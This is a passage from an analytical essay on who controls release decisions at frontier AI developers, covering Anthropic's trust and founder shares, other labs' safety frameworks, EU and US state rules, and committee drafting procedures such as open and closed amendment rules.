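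The trust's power also allows a founder to sit on Anthropic's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust and has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She is one of the seven co-founders and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

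The trust also works slowly. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and it cannot hold back a model's release. If the trustees learned on Monday that the company would release a dangerous model on Friday, they would have to persuade their directors or replace them, and the new board would then have to meet and vote. The trust is therefore better suited to correcting a board that has gone wrong over several years than to stopping one bad release. It influences a particular release mainly because directors know that the trustees will later judge them.

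### How the founders could remove the trust

The seven founders jointly hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four can direct it. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, this control starts to expire if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row. After a 450-day transition, the share disappears and the trust has the most influence on the board.

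Until then, Anthropic's founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the blog thezvi, reached a similar conclusion from the company's registration document. Employees other than the founders hold a special class of shares that carries votes on only a few matters, roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

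Requiring all seven founders to agree gives the trust some protection. If each founder were 80 percent likely to support dissolving it, and they decided independently, all seven would agree only 21 percent of the time. But the founders left OpenAI together and have run a company since 2021, so an argument that convinced four of them might well convince the rest.

Their financial interests also align. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so a delay that lowered the share price by 1 percent would cost each of them over $200 million on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), but each would still lose about $40 million on the 20 percent they would keep. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million per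 person, so the same fall would cost the average employee around $440,000. The trustees would lose nothing, which is a good reason to have them, but it is also a reason to worry, because the people who can remove them have so much more at stake.

The law allows Anthropic's directors to choose safety. In its filing, the company warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports. The warning makes it harder for a stockholder to complain later that a delay came as a surprise, but it doesn't require anyone to order the delay.

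### Who approves a release at Anthropic

Under the 2025 versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic's safety framework), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's tests and safeguards were good enough for release. They informed the board and the trust before going ahead, but needed neither's approval. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. Anthropic had also set up an executive risk council by March 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

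Telling the board beforehand gives the directors a chance to object, but in Bovens's terms it only provides information. The officer's independence therefore matters more. In 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist. Kaplan understood the models, but he was also judging the results of research he helped to lead, and he had a founder's stake in the company.

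A company's written commitments restrain it only until it changes them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards in May 2025 before it had fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and that its policy did define the capabilities that would call for the fourth level. Both accounts can be right, since the company followed the policy it had at the time but gave anyone who had relied on the 2023 promise less than it offered.

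Version 3, in force since February 24, 2026, rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of Anthropic's models. It also dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, it no longer promises to pause.

The argument for the exception is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But every company can use the same argument. If three developers are close together and each will pause only when clearly ahead, none will pause, however dangerous their models become. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. The exception also depends on a judgment about who is ahead, which managers are well placed to make in their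 own favour. A board could limit this by having someone outside management decide whether the company has a significant lead.

Risk Reports partly make up for the weaker pledge because they give outside evaluators specific claims to check. But they only describe the risk to whoever decides whether to pause, whereas a pledge to pause can settle that decision in advance.

### What the stock-market listing added

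The Standard reports that Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is a founder or an employee of Anthropic. But under Delaware's default rules, both members have to attend and agree, so the committee can't act if one is ill or they disagree. A third member would fix this. Somebody who has tested AI models would be especially useful, given thezvi's complaint that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

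Faster development makes the committee's job harder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI does some of the work. A committee that meets four times a year then has about twice as much development to review at each meeting, so it needs either more staff or more frequent meetings.

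On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that the company will not bend to business or political pressure. His promise goes further than version 3 of the policy, which makes an exception for competition. If Amodei meant it literally, the board could write it into the next version. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. It would be easier then to hold the company to a written rule than to a speech.

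### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have published less about who decides. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 required one or more internal councils to approve the plan for dealing with a model that comes close to a dangerous level of ability. The framework named three: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Senior DeepMind staff have led the first two. The list was introduced with "such as", so managers could send a plan to some other body, and the framework didn't explain what happens if two councils disagree.

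Microsoft and OpenAI have shared a Deployment Safety Board that reviewed powerful new models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it in 2024. The board had formal authority, but engineers could evidently launch a model without its approval. Microsoft's own *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) leaves the final decision on a high-risk model to executive officers or their delegates, subject to the company's usual internal audit and board oversight.

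Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) has a panel of reviewers assess the risk that remains after safeguards. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. The framework doesn't name the team's members or give the board of directors a role in the decision. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers and lets employees report concerns anonymously, but it doesn't name a body that must approve a release.

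The table compares these arrangements with those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The entries for the last five companies are based on their 2025 frameworks, and "not stated" means the framework doesn't include the information.

| Developer | Who can stop a release | Who appoints them | To whom they report | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board, by changing the committee's powers or members |
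| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board appoints the chief executive | The board, with the trust also informed | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Company leadership | Company leadership and the board | The chief executive and the board |
| Meta | An unnamed leadership team | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls most shareholder votes |
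| xAI | No body named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but Elon Musk controls the company |

Only OpenAI gives the power to stop a product to a body separate from management. At the other developers, managers would in effect be stopping their own product, which they may well do when the danger is obvious. A separate body is most likely to decide differently from managers when the danger is uncertain and a rival is about to launch.

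Ordinary shareholders are a poor substitute for such a body. The Straits Times reports that Meta's investors raised children's safety at annual meetings for years and the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. The article also says that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, concentrated power in Musk's hands when it listed its shares.

### What Europe's code asks for

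Regulators can respond to these gaps by telling companies how to arrange their oversight, or by making them describe whatever arrangement they have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to prescribing a structure. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter commits signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for very large risks:

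- overseeing how the company handles them
- managing them in the teams that build and sell the models
- supporting and monitoring those teams
- giving assurance that the whole system works

Companies may adapt these roles to their own organisation. But a company counts as complying if it gives oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and monitoring to a senior executive who doesn't also run the activities that create the risk. A chief scientist who is also the Responsible Scaling Officer would probably not meet the condition for monitoring, so the company would have to justify its arrangement another way. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, a duty that would be hard to reconcile with a committee that has no analysts.

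The code offers a safe option but does not require it, which suits a field where nobody knows which structure is best. Its main weakness is that signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, although the AI Act still applies to the company, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### What the American states ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. The framework has to describe the company's internal governance, but the law doesn't require a safety committee or a risk officer, so a company can meet this requirement by stating that its managers make all the decisions.

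SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. Developers must share those reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. This makes it much harder for directors to claim that nobody warned them. The law may also strengthen stockholders' *Caremark* claims, because a developer that breaks its own framework now breaks California law.

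The argument for disclosure is that regulators don't have to guess which structure works. Adams and colleagues' study of outsider-only committees gives some reason for caution about requiring them everywhere, because such a rule might also reduce what committee members learn. Publication lets investors, employees and researchers compare companies. Stelling and colleagues could score companies' frameworks only because those were public.

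But a law that punishes companies for breaking their promises also encourages them to make vague ones. Suppose one company promises at least 30 days of testing and another promises "appropriate" testing, and both test a model for 20 days. The state can easily show that the first company broke its framework, while the second has a good defence. A sensible lawyer will therefore recommend the second wording. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue in about eight minutes, so bad publicity is likely to matter more to it than the fine.

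New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks, because the governor and legislators amended it after passage to resemble California's law. The original bill would have required each developer's safety protocol to name senior staff responsible for compliance, a small structural requirement that is easy to meet. Naming people doesn't make them independent, but a regulator would know whom to question first, which helps with Bovens's problem of many hands.

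Illinois's SB 315 takes another approach by requiring annual audits. The company decides its own internal structure, and an outside auditor checks whether it does what it promised in its documents. This addresses the main weakness of scoring documents. How well it works will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did with audits of polluting plants in Gujarat. A yearly audit is also slow for a company that releases a model every few weeks, so it is better suited to checking procedures than individual releases.

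### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord calls for an independent board committee, an internal oversight team and outside auditors, which is more structure than the state laws prescribe. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are among its six signatories, but Microsoft is not. A truly independent board committee would be a large change from Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks.

Prescribing a committee gives someone a duty to ask about safety, which apparently nobody on Blue Bell's board had. But a company can create a committee that meets the description and achieves little. Two busy directors could meet for an hour each quarter, with no analysts and no power to hold back a model, and the company could still report that it has an independent committee. The accord is also unenforceable, so a signatory that lets its committee lapse mainly risks its reputation.

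A board can make the promise harder to break by writing the committee's powers into the company's certificate of incorporation. In Delaware, directors can't change the certificate without a stockholder vote. This adds little protection if the company's founders control most of the votes, unless changing the clause also requires the consent of someone they don't control.

A disclosure law could avoid rewarding vagueness by requiring developers to answer fixed questions. Each developer would have to state who can stop a release, who appoints those people, whom they report to and who can overrule them, and disclose any change within a set number of days. A company could still answer that the chief executive decides everything, but it could no longer leave the question open with a phrase like "as appropriate".

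## Overseeing a group that drafts rules or standards

A board can oversee a safety committee by sampling its decisions and correcting later ones. But a drafting group, such as one writing a safety framework or technical standard, may spend a year on a single text, and its mistakes often show only when people try to apply the text.

The governing body can control the text in three ways. It writes the group's *terms of reference*, or brief, which state what the text is for and what it must cover. It can keep or give up the right to amend the draft, and it holds the final vote. The right to amend causes the most trouble, because the group has little reason to work carefully if the governing body plans to rewrite its draft anyway.

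### Giving up the right to amend

In the late nineteenth century, the US House of Representatives increasingly stopped its members from amending bills that its committees had written. The House sets its own rules by majority vote, so the majority was limiting its own power. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) explains why a majority might want to do this.

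Their model compares two procedures. Under an *open rule*, the parent body can change the committee's proposal however it likes. Under a *closed rule*, it can only accept the proposal or keep the existing policy. The committee decides whether to spend resources on research, and the parent body can see whether the committee did the research but not what the committee found.

Suppose a group at the invented company is drafting a rule on how many days a type of model must spend in testing. The existing rule requires 50. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the group wants ten more days than the board does. Under an open rule, the group is only giving advice, so the board can believe only a vague version of what the group says.

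Under a closed rule, what happens depends on the right number:

- If it is below 40 or above 80, the group proposes the number it wants. The board accepts, because ten days too many is no worse than staying at 50.
- If it is between 40 and 60, the board keeps the existing rule.
- If it is between 60 and 80, the group proposes 90. The board can tell only that the right number is somewhere in that range, so 90 looks no worse than 50, and it accepts.

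The table gives the results on the same scale as the earlier examples. The last column shows the highest research cost the group would accept.

| Procedure | Board's average loss | Typical miss | Highest research cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research under either rule | 0.083 | 29 days | – |
| Open rule, with research | 0.031 | 18 days | 0.053 |
| Closed rule, with research | 0.015 | 12 days | 0.088 |

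The closed rule makes the required test ten days too long on average, whereas the open rule gets the average right. But the board gains more from the better information under the closed rule than it loses from the bias. The closed rule also encourages research, because the group's findings have more influence on the result. If research imposes a burden of 0.07 on the group, the group will do it only under a closed rule, and an open rule will leave the board with a typical miss of 29 days.

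Gilligan and Krehbiel also show when this stops working. In the example, once the group's bias exceeds about 16 days, the board does better with an open rule if the group would do the research under either rule. If the group would do the research only under a closed rule, the board may still prefer a closed rule. If the group is very biased, an open rule is at least as good for the board, whatever the research costs.

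A closed rule is especially risky when the group is very biased and the existing policy is bad. Suppose everyone knows that 50 days is right, but the group wants 90. If the existing policy is already 50 days, the board can safely reject the proposal. If there is no policy, the board will accept 90 days because having no required testing is worse. A governing body therefore needs to decide, before the group starts writing, what will happen if it rejects the draft.

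The governing body also has to keep its promise not to amend the committee's draft. Gilligan and Krehbiel suggest that the House made such promises more credible by giving control of procedure to others, such as the Speaker and the Rules Committee. But Hirsch and Shotts point out in *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power* that the House usually chooses the rule for a bill after the committee has written it, so a committee that expects a closed rule, which bars amendments, may not get one. A board can avoid this problem by putting the voting rule in the committee's brief.

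A closed rule works best alongside other measures. After repeatedly failing to pass national energy legislation in the 1970s, the House set up a special committee that had extra staff and was more moderate than many of the committees that had been fighting over the subject. The House allowed only the amendments that this committee proposed, and the bill passed, though one case can't show which of the three changes mattered.

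### When an open rule works better

The case for a closed rule assumes that the governing body can use the group's knowledge in a different text. If research shows that 50 days of testing is enough, the board can use that number in any rule it writes. But much of a drafter's work is useful only in the text it was done for. A group may spend months making its definitions, tests and deadlines fit together, and a board that changes the central definition loses most of that work.

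Hirsch and Shotts found that in this case an open rule makes the group work harder. Suppose the board wants 50 days of testing and the group wants 70. Under an open rule, the board will change 70 to 50 unless the draft is so well made that the board would rather accept 20 extra days than spoil it, so the group has to make it that good. Under a closed rule with an existing requirement of ten days, the board would accept even a clumsy draft that said 70, so the group can get what it wants without the extra work.

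In one model, a closed rule is never the best choice when the group's work is specific to one text. The parent body in this model may also want drafters with strong views, because they will work hardest to write a text that nobody wants to change. This improves quality, but a well-made draft can then carry a bias that the governing body accepts only because correcting it would be too much trouble.

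The choice of rule also depends on the mix of members. Krishna (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, found that when committee members have different biases, an open rule can be fully efficient, while a closed rule always wastes some information. Such members resemble the two opposed advisers discussed earlier, who keep each other honest. When the members all lean the same way, the closed rule does better. However, research on Congress has linked mixed committees with more restrictive rules, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

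Some parts of a safety framework, such as the finding that a hacking test misses half of all dangerous models, would be useful in any framework, while others, such as the wording that connects the test to a release decision, are useful only in that one. A board could reasonably keep the right to amend a few clauses that express its own values, like how much risk to accept, and vote on the technical clauses as a single package.

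### Approving a text line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its governing body far more control over the text. Scientists write its long reports, but the member governments approve each report's *summary for policymakers* line by line. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes this process, based partly on her observations of the panel's meetings.

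Governments first approve an outline with chapter titles and suggested points to cover. The authors then draft on their own, and governments comment on a later draft of the report and its summary. Finally, delegates and authors meet for about a week, or two weeks online, and go through the summary with every change visible on a screen. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they discuss it with the authors in a corner of the room or a corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a formal group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country.

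The authors protect the summary's accuracy. Delegates can ask for different wording, but changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the panel to severe criticism. If the two sides can't agree, the summary can record the disagreement in a footnote, or the governments can agree to delete the passage. Authors find deletions very frustrating and sometimes resist them. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the panel's 2014 synthesis report, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The delegates became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

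Approval by consensus makes deletions likely. If each of the panel's 195 member countries independently had only a 1 percent chance of objecting to a sentence, at least one would object 86 percent of the time. Most objections end in a compromise, but a government that wants a sentence removed has an advantage over one that wants it kept, because leaving it out requires no one's approval.

Studies disagree about how this changes the summaries. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) followed one summary through all its revisions. Most changes linked to government review came before the final session, when the authors were mainly trying to make the text clearer and more rigorous. Changes made during the session had more to do with policy relevance, the range of examples and shades of expert judgement. The summaries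 were about as readable as comparable documents from other bodies. According to Carnegie Science, the process usually lengthened the text but could shorten it where a subject was politically very sensitive.

Christopher Field, one of the researchers, had helped lead the panel's work, so he was partly assessing his own efforts. A count of changes also misses what the authors left out in advance. De Pryck notes that authors learn from government comments which statements will be contested, and may censor themselves as a result. Few changes in the final session may mean that governments had little influence or that they had already used it earlier in the drafting.

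Some deletions are well known. In 2014, governments fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both were relevant to the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. More recently, Finland wanted the summary to say that fossil fuels were the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, a second-hand account based on a journalist's Twitter thread.

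*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* found that the panel's summaries for policymakers lean towards the more severe end of the technical evidence, though they stay within the accepted scientific ranges. The study used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the panel's technical summaries, its summaries for policymakers and newspaper reports. Authors and governments produce the summaries for policymakers together, so the study can't separate the effect of the approval session. This finding and the earlier one may both be right, since governments could remove awkward statements about who is responsible while the numbers that remain emphasise the larger harms.

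Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue that a shared nationality between a report's authors and governments can also bias the report. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, they examined government comments on the panel's latest summary about reducing emissions.

Governments that have approved a report find it harder to disown, but approval doesn't guarantee support. After approving a 2018 report on warming of 1.5 degrees, the United States asked to have it recorded in the minutes that its approval didn't mean it endorsed every finding. It later joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a UN text that would have "welcomed" the report.

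A company's board has much less reason to work this way, because it can order its managers to follow a framework, whereas the panel needs the consent of governments that can ignore it. The useful part for a board is the division of labour, in which the governing body can question any sentence but can't make the authors sign something they believe is false.

### Europe's code of practice for AI

The European Union used a process closer to a closed rule for its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The brief came from the AI Act, which lists the duties of companies that develop such models and requires the code to explain how to meet them. The European Commission's AI Office organised the work, but independent experts drafted the code.

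Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, led four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. When the work began in September 2024, nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including AI developers, other companies, copyright holders, academics and campaigners. They could comment on each draft, but the chairs decided what to change.

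The first draft of the code appeared in November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025. The final text was due by May 2 but came out on July 10. On August 1, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, concluded that the code was an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. In effect, they voted on the whole text. If the code had come too late or been inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

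The drafters also needed developers to accept the text, because no company has to sign it. A draft that was too lax might have failed the Commission's assessment, but few companies might have signed a very strict one. Being able to refuse gave developers a form of influence over the drafting that campaigners and copyright holders didn't have.

Meta, which refused to sign the code, said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, called the burden on developers disproportionate. The claim that the code went beyond the Act was serious, because the Act was the drafters' brief and they had no mandate to add duties that the legislature didn't impose. But the Act requires companies to assess and reduce very large risks without specifying how, so any useful code has to add detail.

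Civil-society groups complained about access and about what the drafters left out. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objected that the developers of AI models had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the drafts neglected the danger to reliable news. Others objected when the third draft made it optional for companies to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. Copyright holders thought the final text gave them too little protection.

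Complaints from both sides don't show that the code struck the right balance. The separate workshops had a good justification, since only the developers know how they test their models. But they also let the companies that would have to follow the rules argue privately for easier ones. The AI Office could have reduced the suspicion by publishing a record of each workshop and a list of the changes that followed it.

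The process moved so fast that it was hard to check how the chairs used the comments. The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs had five weeks between the first and second drafts. If 500 participants had sent three pages each, the chairs and vice-chairs would have had 1,500 pages to consider while rewriting the text. A governing body that invites this many comments also has to pay for people to sort and answer them.

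### Europe's late standards

The AI Act also relies on technical standards for high-risk systems, such as software that helps choose job applicants. A company that follows an approved European standard is legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. In May 2023, the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards by April 30, 2025. The standards were to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21.

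The committee, JTC 21, missed its deadline. National standards bodies nominate experts, who write the texts and try to reach a consensus, and the national bodies then vote. This process is slow even for familiar products, and JTC 21 had to turn broad legal aims, such as protecting fundamental rights, into requirements that an engineer can check. The Commission also made its request before legislators had finished negotiating the AI Act.

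In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took the exceptional step of letting a small group of experts already involved in the work finish the drafts that were furthest behind. They also allowed a standard to skip the usual second vote if the national bodies supported it in the first. Some members objected that a handful of people would settle texts that all members had a right to shape.

Using a small group to finish a text is reasonable, because dozens of people can't edit a sentence efficiently. But CEN and CENELEC gave the group more influence and removed a later check on its work at the same time. The first vote is still a safeguard if the national bodies have enough time to read the drafts. It would also help if the group had to explain in writing why it rejected a member's earlier proposal, since the member may otherwise learn of the rejection only from the finished text.

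Here too, if the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt *common specifications* of its own, which give companies the same legal benefit. This reduces the committee's power to delay the law, but the threat is limited because the Commission would need many of the same experts, would also have to consult others, and might not finish any sooner.

CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the main standards ready by late 2026. A finished standard doesn't bring the legal benefit until the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. This is fairer to companies that would otherwise have had to follow rules without knowing how, but it also benefits anyone who preferred to have no rules. A governing body that extends a deadline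 should therefore ask who benefits if the group is late again.

### Two frameworks at OpenAI

Inside an AI developer, the people who draft a safety framework often work for the managers it is supposed to restrain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, sets out how the company deals with the most serious risks of its models. In May 2026, the company added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code.

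The newer document lists who may propose changes to it, including the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the general counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates are needed. Managers then present any important change to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publish the change with reasons within 30 days.

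The "Update and approval process" section doesn't specify who approves an update. Presenting a change to the committee doesn't give it a vote, and the document doesn't specify whether the committee sees the change before it takes effect. The committee may well have the power to approve changes under its unpublished mandate. If it doesn't, managers can change the rules the committee uses to review models.

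Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. Its comparison lists four differences.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model with critical abilities | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
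| Safety Advisory Group | Decides on dangers, thresholds and safeguards | Makes recommendations |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered only in some cases |

The differences matter because OpenAI has named the newer document its official framework under SB 53, so breaking it can lead to a fine. The company seems to have put its stronger promises in the document that the law doesn't enforce.

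OpenAI (2026) gave a different account when it published the new framework. It said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applies the relevant parts to legal requirements. According to the new framework, the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and the older one doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. These are reasonable grounds for having two documents, but they don't explain why the legal one couldn't also include the promise to stop development.

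The comparison is also slightly harsh on that point. Under the newer framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which suggests that it would not do so otherwise. But this is only implied, whereas the rule against releasing such a model without further safeguards is explicit.

The older framework's problem is that nobody has kept it up to date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year. By September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, it still described the company as it was before the restructuring and didn't mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a release. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework after the Hugging Face attack. Missing a review date therefore needs to have a consequence, such as a ban on selling models with new dangerous abilities until the review is done.

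Changes to a framework can also weaken it without outsiders noticing. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' commitments had become weaker or less specific between versions. Without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. OpenAI's promise to publish such a list is an improvement, and a board could demand one from its own staff before it votes. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a clearly stated limit on risk makes later weakening easier to see.

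### A drafting procedure for a board

Suppose the board of the invented company wants a new framework for hacking risks. It appoints five drafters: two engineers, the head of security, a product manager and an outside expert. They have twenty weeks. The board starts by adopting a brief:

> The group will write rules for testing and releasing models that could help someone break into computer networks. The rules must state which test results stop a release, who decides, and who can overrule that decision. The board will set the acceptable level of risk itself and accept or reject the rest of the text as a whole. If the board has not adopted new rules by week 20, every such model must spend at least 60 days in testing until the board adopts them.

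The last sentence gives drafters a reason to finish. If the existing rules stayed in force, a product manager who liked them could delay the work by raising one more question at each meeting. A 60-day minimum is inconvenient enough to discourage this, but safe enough that the board can still reject a bad draft. The head of security might be happy with that minimum, so the board should watch for delay from the head of security as well.

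The group delivers an outline in week 4, a full draft in week 12 and a final text in week 17. The directors should give the outline the most attention. If they want the rules to cover models used only inside the company, the group can make that change in an afternoon in week 4, but by week 17 it could mean rewriting half the text. At each milestone, the board can openly change the brief, but individual directors don't send instructions to the drafters.

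Until the full draft is ready, directors comment only on aims. "A model shouldn't go on sale while its tests are inconclusive" is a comment on aims, because the group can achieve it in several ways. A director who wants to change "may" to "shall" in clause 6 probably wants the clause to be binding, and should say that instead of proposing the wording. The drafters can then check whether making it binding would cause a problem elsewhere.

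After week 12, directors, the safety committee, engineers and a few outsiders have two weeks to raise objections, in a single round. The group has to approach the outsiders itself. Each objection names a clause, describes a case where the clause would give the wrong result, and explains what should happen instead. For example, an engineer might point out that a model could pass the hacking test in English and fail it in Russian. The group changes the text or explains in writing why it hasn't. Everybody sees all the objections and answers, including those from the product teams.

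The board votes in week 19. With the final text, it receives a list of every existing commitment that the new rules would weaken and the reason for each change. It first sets the acceptable level of risk, which any director can propose to amend, and then accepts or rejects the rest of the text. If it rejects the text, it sends the draft back once, with its reasons, and the 60-day minimum applies from week 20. If it rejects the second version too, the board needs a different brief or different drafters.

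The board should choose an open rule at the start, which lets it amend any clause, if it can't find drafters whose views are reasonably close to its own or if it has deliberately appointed people who disagree with each other. Each amendment should go to the drafters for two days before the vote, so that they can tell the directors what else it would change.
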